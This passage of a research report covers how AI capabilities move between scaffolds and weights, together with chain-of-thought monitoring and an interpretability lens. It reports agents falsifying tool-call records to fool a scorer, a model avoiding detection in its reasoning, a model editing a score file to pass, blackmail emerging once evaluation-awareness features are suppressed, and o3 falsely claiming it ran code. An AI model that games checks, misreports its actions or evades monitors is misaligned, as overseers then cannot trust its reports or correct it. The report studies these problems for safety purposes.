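The incident also weakens the assumption that the calls and results in a transcript really happened. The agents had falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique, but acknowledged that it could have missed better ones. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. A tool call is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot tamper with the software that records it. An auditor who suspects tampering would have to compare the transcript with a separate log, such as the one kept by the database that received the query.

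### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's plan after the incident included more monitoring of chains of thought. A week later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

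Earlier models had little control over their chains of thought, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this as reassuring. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It also attributes Astra's less readable reasoning to a design called recurrent depth, which would make Astra related to the looped models, but OpenAI's overview mentions no such design.

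A model that can avoid detection on request may not do so unprompted. OpenAI's tests found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Its ability to avoid detection makes that lower count harder to interpret. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote less incriminating text there would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. METR had raised this concern about future models after testing Sol in June.

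OpenAI now monitors all of its outside customers' tool-using sessions with Astra, which it says takes significant computing power. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

### Reading the network itself

If people could read the hidden computation directly, they would depend less on the other three kinds of evidence, and putting capabilities in the weights would reduce transparency less. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, offers the strongest recent support for the hope that people will be able to do this. It describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

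At each layer ℓ, a network represents its work at a given token as a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to h affect the final layer, and averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The reading is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W is the model's own table for turning final-layer numbers into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally disposed to say about a concept and filters out the effects of one particular text.

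Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answers 8 without writing "spider", but the word appears in the lens partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They could test the supposed intermediate step by changing it and seeing whether the answer changed too, which an overseer can't do with a model's stated reason.

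The lens has also picked up misbehaviour. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. An overseer could have found the edit in an ordinary log, so the lens mainly added evidence of intent. The lens revealed more in a staged scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does so in that test, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. With those patterns switched off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

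The lens shows only part of what a network does. About 25 of its word patterns are typically active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the network's activity. It misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest patterns, the model still wrote fluently and did as well as before on multiple-choice questions, so those abilities relied on activity the lens doesn't show.

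Other abilities did depend on these patterns. Without them, the model did worse than a smaller Claude model on TriviaQA, where it has to recall facts and write them out, and its multi-step reasoning collapsed. Elementary mathematics held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its internal workspace. So if training moves written steps into the network, the lens may be able to find some of them.

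If an overseer wanted to check the figure of 4,182 orders, though, the lens would be a poor substitute for a query. It might show that the concept of March was active in the model, or that the model was guessing, but it would not identify the training records behind the number or show whether they were out of date. Using the lens also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't normally give to outside auditors of closed models. Anthropic has released the lens's code, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

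It is also unclear whether the lens would stay informative if developers trained against it. Gurnee and colleagues taught a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in sessions without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the patterns for those words largely undid the improvement, so in this case the lens reading and the behaviour changed together. But if training penalised a model for incriminating words in the lens, the words might disappear without the behaviour improving, much as Guan and colleagues' model learned to write less when they rewarded it for being hard to predict.

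## How capabilities move between scaffolds and weights

Customers can record a model's work and train another model on the recordings, so a capability trained into the weights may not stay private, even if its developer expects it to. A developer who writes a capability into a scaffold may expect it to work with any model, but training can leave a model unable to do its best work outside one particular scaffold.

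### Session records as training data

Supervised fine-tuning can use records of an agent's sessions, which both the model's developer and its customers can collect. A company that connects its own scaffold to someone else's model has the whole session except any reasoning the provider withholds.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It reports that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

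| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a rubric, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, coordinating tools |

Anthropic writes that every campaign targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, although its list for DeepSeek includes neither tool use nor coding. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model mid-campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

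DeepSeek used some of the prompts to try to get around the limits of what a session record contains. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This text may not match the reasoning that led to the answer, but another model can still train on it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that its judgement could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which lets a student model learn without imitating Claude's own answers.

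All these figures come from Anthropic. The company says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but its post doesn't include the logs. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, presented the account as an accusation and as part of a long dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used when developers apply it to their own models. The company also has a political interest in the matter, because it supports export controls on advanced chips and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

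The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability moved, and Anthropic does not estimate how much the rival models improved. Ye and colleagues found with spreadsheets that imitating a stronger agent can even make a model worse. But *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) found, with a different kind of extraction, that a few hundred well-chosen sessions can make a large difference.

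Thangarajah and colleagues trained the working habits of a scaffold, Claude Code, into a model's weights. Claude Code is closed-source and built for Anthropic's models, but it communicates with them over a network connection. The researchers placed a program in the middle that translated the requests, so that Claude Code could run with GLM-4.7, an open model from another company. They kept 576 sessions in which GLM-4.7 had correctly fixed a reported bug, and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on them. No Claude model contributed to the training data. Qwen3-Coder's score under Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-repair benchmark, rose from 42.8% to 52.8%.

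Some of this gain may come from general practice at fixing bugs. Still, the experiment shows that even if a scaffold's source code is secret, outsiders can train on the procedure it imposes by running the scaffold and recording what happens.

Safeguards may not move with the capability. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. This is plausible for safeguards in separate software, such as a program that screens requests, because a model trained on the original's successful answers doesn't learn what that software would have blocked.

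### Gains that depend on the training scaffold

Training can make a model better in one scaffold without making it equally better in others. The loss in performance when a trained model moves to a different scaffold is its scaffold dependence:

scaffold dependence = S(w', h_training) − S(w', h_other)

A positive value doesn't prove that training caused the loss, since the other scaffold may be worse for every model. A fair test also requires running the untrained model in both scaffolds.

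Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested whether training in several scaffolds produces skills that carry over to a new one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful programming sessions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded sessions from four scaffolds: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. Finally, they tested the model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, including in a minimal scaffold it had never trained in.

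Because GRPO scores each attempt against others at the same task, a developer who trains in several scaffolds has to choose which attempts to compare. If r is an attempt's reward, the two options are

A_within = (r − mean for this task in this scaffold) / (standard deviation of the same group)

A_cross = (r − mean for this task in all scaffolds) / (standard deviation of the same group)

Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and every attempt fails in Aider. Under the within-scaffold rule, each attempt's reward equals its group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The cross-scaffold rule rewards the OpenHands attempts and penalises the Aider ones. This gives the model more to learn from, but part of what it learns may be how to work in OpenHands. In the data, 55.1% of sessions had an advantage of zero under the within-scaffold rule,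 and none did under the cross-scaffold rule.

| Qwen3-8B, % of tasks solved | Aider | SWE-agent | Qwen Code | OpenHands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.59 | 4.04 | 7.44 | 8.13 | 5.55 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.97 | 4.85 | 7.44 | 8.53 | 5.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, within-scaffold rule | 1.66 | 5.86 | 6.94 | 10.24 | 6.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, cross-scaffold rule | 2.70 | 5.35 | 7.44 | 10.34 | 6.46 |

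Reinforcement learning added an average of 0.48 points under the within-scaffold rule and 0.77 under the cross-scaffold rule. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero after correcting for multiple comparisons. The choice of scaffold made a much bigger difference. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a gap of 7.13 points.

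Neither rule produced a significant gain in the unseen scaffold. With eight attempts per task, the estimated changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. A test of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.9 to 1.1 points, so the full 0.77-point gain from the training scaffolds could have carried over undetected. The result is better evidence that the gain was small than that it failed to transfer.

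The scaffold also influenced how the model worked more than training did. Le and colleagues counted how often the model searched, edited and ran tests. Reinforcement learning under the cross-scaffold rule hardly changed these frequencies within a given scaffold, but moving the model to another scaffold changed them a lot. On their measure of divergence, the smallest difference between scaffolds was at least 59 times the largest difference before and after this training.

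### A model that stops finishing its work

*CoTrace* (2026) reports larger effects from training a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B. The experiment alternated between searching for a better scaffold and training the model on work done in the adopted scaffold. With supervised fine-tuning, the number of tasks solved rose from 78 to 88 out of 102 command-line tasks, and 6 of the 10 additional tasks were due to the new weights. With reinforcement learning, it rose to 90, and 7 of the 12 additional tasks were due to the weights.

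The team then tested the models on 300 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which had not been used in training. Each version ran both in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold built by others, and in the scaffold from its own line of development.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | Solved in its own scaffold | Runs without a patch, mini-SWE-agent | Runs without a patch, own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
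| Untrained | 34.7% | 37.3% | 108 | 59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.7% | 35.0% | 155 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% | 84 | 36 |

The fine-tuned model scored 10.3 points lower in the foreign scaffold than in its own. The drop was 2.6 points for the untrained model and 4.3 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only in mini-SWE-agent would conclude that fine-tuning had badly damaged the model.

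Most of the decline came from runs that ended without a patch, the set of code changes that the benchmark tests. In mini-SWE-agent, more than half of the fine-tuned model's runs ended this way. Among the runs that did produce a patch, all three versions solved between 51% and 54%. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to repair code about as well as before but to be worse at completing the procedure in an unfamiliar scaffold. The comparison is imperfect because runs that produce a patch may involve easier tasks.

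Even in the right scaffold, the fine-tuned model scored 2.3 points lower than the untrained model in its own scaffold, so fine-tuning wasn't worthwhile on these tasks. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored highest in both scaffolds, but when each model used its own scaffold, its lead over the untrained model was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Model weights can depend on a scaffold without depending on every detail of it. In one stage of the experiment, a weight update let the model solve four more tasks under both the old and new versions of the scaffold. The two versions shared most of their design, and the new weights did not rely on the parts that had changed.

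The same study suggests that session records become less useful for training when the scaffold that produced them is discarded. Training on 149 to 308 sessions per round, pooled from all the candidate scaffolds in a search, never improved the model enough for the team to keep the new weights. Training on 30 to 50 sessions from the scaffold they had adopted produced the six-task gain. But the two datasets also differed in recency and in the number of sessions per task. Pooled sessions also helped in another kind of search. The team ran each line of development only once, and scores typically varied by about two tasks between repeated evaluations.

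### Training habits that transfer

Thangarajah and colleagues found large differences between scaffolds in four models with 30 to 32 billion parameters that other developers had fine-tuned for programming. The SWE-Lego and Nebius models had been trained on OpenHands sessions, and the other two on other data. The figures in parentheses show each model's lead, in the same scaffold, over the model it was fine-tuned from.

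| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
| Nebius | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |
| SERA | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning caused the divergence, because the untrained models' scores were closer together. They were closer in percentage points, but the untrained models also had lower scores to begin with, so they had fewer points to lose. The untrained Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional drop than any of the three models trained from it showed between the same scaffolds.

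The fine-tuned models' leads over the untrained models are more mixed. SWE-Lego's lead was larger in mini-SWE-agent, where it had never trained, than in OpenHands, while Nebius kept only about a quarter of its lead in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego collapsed in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most runs contained no usable action. A translation layer might fix that without retraining. The exact drops are uncertain because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests of these models themselves.

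They suspected that models mainly learn a scaffold's way of planning, such as when to stop exploring and how to divide up the work, so their 576 Claude Code sessions had separate planning and repair stages. They trained a model on both stages, then tested it in two scaffolds not used in its training.

| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Untrained, no plan | Trained, no plan | Untrained, writes a plan first | Trained, writes a plan first |
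|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training scaffold) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues report gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent, but these figures compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. When both models have a plan or neither does, the gains are 1.6 to 2.0 points in OpenCode and 3.8 to 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code, the gains are 10.0 points without a plan and 7.6 with one. Some of what the model learned probably carried over, though the smallest of these gains amounts to eight tasks out of 500.

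It is harder to tell whether the model learned to plan. A copy trained only on the planning stage scored 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan, slightly better than the copy trained on both stages. But the agent had to explore the code before writing a plan, so that stage provided about 25 training examples per task. The copy could have learned from these to navigate a project in Claude Code. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained only on repair steps, a control the study lacks.

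### How far the small-model results extend

The models in these three studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the clear losses followed supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen3-8B versions solved only about 2% to 10% of their tasks, and Le and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their findings apply to stronger agents. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to their size in a leading commercial model.

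A larger model might depend less on its training scaffold because it can work out an unfamiliar interface from the tool descriptions. Developers also train models to be less dependent, and Le and colleagues note that the makers of Kimi K3 varied the scaffold during training. Variety isn't always enough, since Nex-N1 trained on sessions in many formats and still did badly in mini-SWE-agent.

Companies that sell both a model and a scaffold also have a reason to train the two together, which could increase the model's dependence on the scaffold. *PolyWorkBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in Claude Code than in Codex. Joint training could explain this, but Claude Code could also have been the better scaffold for those tasks. Testing the same model in both scaffolds, before and after its agent training, would distinguish these explanations, but it requires weights that companies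 keep private.

### Tool habits without the tools

A model can also carry its tool-use habits into a setting where the tools are missing. If it calls a missing tool, as one of Ye and colleagues' student models did, the scaffold can detect the mistake immediately. The mistake is harder to notice if the model's output describes a tool call that never happened and gives a result.

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python programs, although the testers had given it no way to run code. In some cases it said it had used a laptop outside the chat, and it tended to defend its claims when the testers challenged them. Among several possible causes, Transluce suggested that pretending to run a program might help a model organise a calculation. If training rewards only the final answer, it could then reinforce the pretence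 even on tasks where the tool is switched off. Transluce could not check this without access to o3's training.

Later experiments found related behaviour. Guan and colleagues' tests produced false claims of success, and Zhao and colleagues' legal model kept citing past cases without its scaffold. Neither result shows how often false claims of tool use occur in ordinary work.

If a model claims to have run a program and the scaffold's log contains no such call, the claim is false. Someone who sees only the final answer can't check the log, so a developer who removes a tool should test whether the model still reports using it. Software could also compare each claimed action with the log before the answer reaches the user.

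### From a strong model to a weak one through code

Capabilities can also move between models without training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. The strong model, called the builder, received the rules of the task, a program showing how to call the weaker model, and 195 sample questions with answers. It could write any combination of code and prompts, test the result on the samples and revise it. The researchers then tested the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions the builder had not seen.

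The questions came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves them to a shelf. A question might ask where Anna thinks the keys are, and a model may wrongly answer with their real location. Code can avoid this mistake by recording who was present at each event and updating only those people's beliefs. The model then has little to do except convert the story into entries for that record.

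The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing its weights, and every builder tested produced some improvement. Qian and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to replacing unreliable reasoning with fixed code, sending each type of question to a suitable procedure, and enforcing the answer format. Making GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, or sampling more answers from it, contributed less. Builders that reasoned for longer wrote better scaffolds.

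The system improved, but GPT-5.4-mini itself did not become better at understanding people. On one of the four benchmarks, the best scaffolds used fixed rules to produce the answers, so the score there partly reflects how regular the questions are. A builder can transfer only what it manages to express as code or instructions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions with several layers of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl believes, and in questions that require inferring someone's goal from their actions.

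*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* reports a similar limit for automated scaffold search, which worked best on repetitive tasks. The search also worked best with small models that were already fairly capable, whereas Qian and colleagues found that the weaker of their two target models gained more. Both findings can be true because even a weak model can succeed when the code does nearly all the reasoning, but an agent that has to act on guidance from a scaffold needs some ability of its own.

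A strong model can also help with individual tasks. In another experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a repair plan for each bug and Qwen3-Coder-30B follow it. This raised Qwen's score from 42.8% to 57.8%, compared with 48.2% when it wrote its own plans. Claude could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code, so some of its plans may already have contained the diagnosis. This approach requires paying for the strong model on every task, while a finished scaffold can run without it.

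Scaffolds can also carry improvements from a weaker model to a stronger one. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), an automated search developed a scaffold using only a weaker Qwen model, whose success rate rose from 29.2% to 78.0%. The same scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 84.4% to 93.6%. The net reduction in failures was similar, at 69% for Qwen and 59% for Gemini. Gemini also used some of the scaffold's additions more often. It followed a recipe for specialised calculations in 94.2% of its runs, compared with 30.8% for Qwen.

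These results complicate any plan to control a capability by restricting access to the strongest weights. If a company releases a small open model and sells access to a large one, customers can ask the large model to write scaffolds for the small one. They can then run the small model with those scaffolds on their own computers, where the company can't monitor its use. For now, the evidence covers narrow tasks that procedures capture well. It doesn't show that a scaffold can give a small model the general abilities of the large model that wrote it.

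### Testing a model whose scaffold may change

Because a test score depends on both the weights and the scaffold, Thangarajah and colleagues argue that a published score is incomplete without the scaffold's name. They also argue that developers should report at least one result from a scaffold the model did not train in. In their table, SERA beats SWE-Lego by 1.6 points in OpenHands and by 27.4 in OpenCode but loses by 11.2 in mini-SWE-agent, so a buyer who plans to use mini-SWE-agent would choose the wrong model based on the OpenHands scores.

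Safety testers have a different aim. They want to know the most that anyone could do with the model, which for fixed weights is the highest score over all the scaffolds that people might build:

ceiling(w) = max over h of S(w, h)

Apart from measurement error, any test gives only a lower bound on this ceiling, so a low score in a scaffold that suits the model badly is weak evidence that the model is safe to release. If outsiders can retrain the weights, the ceiling has to cover the retrained versions too.

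Developers who sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to adjusting the scaffold, tools and computing budget so that their tests of models that could pose systemic risks don't understate what those models can do. They also commit to matching the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and to using scaffolds and tools equivalent to those they expect in real use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly called for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time.

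Such rules leave testers to decide how much effort to spend on finding a good scaffold. A developer could satisfy the rules by testing with its own product's scaffold and miss one that works better for a particular kind of misuse. Better scaffolds can also appear after release, including ones written by newer models. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests and restrict access if the results have changed. If the weights are public, the developer can still repeat the tests but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
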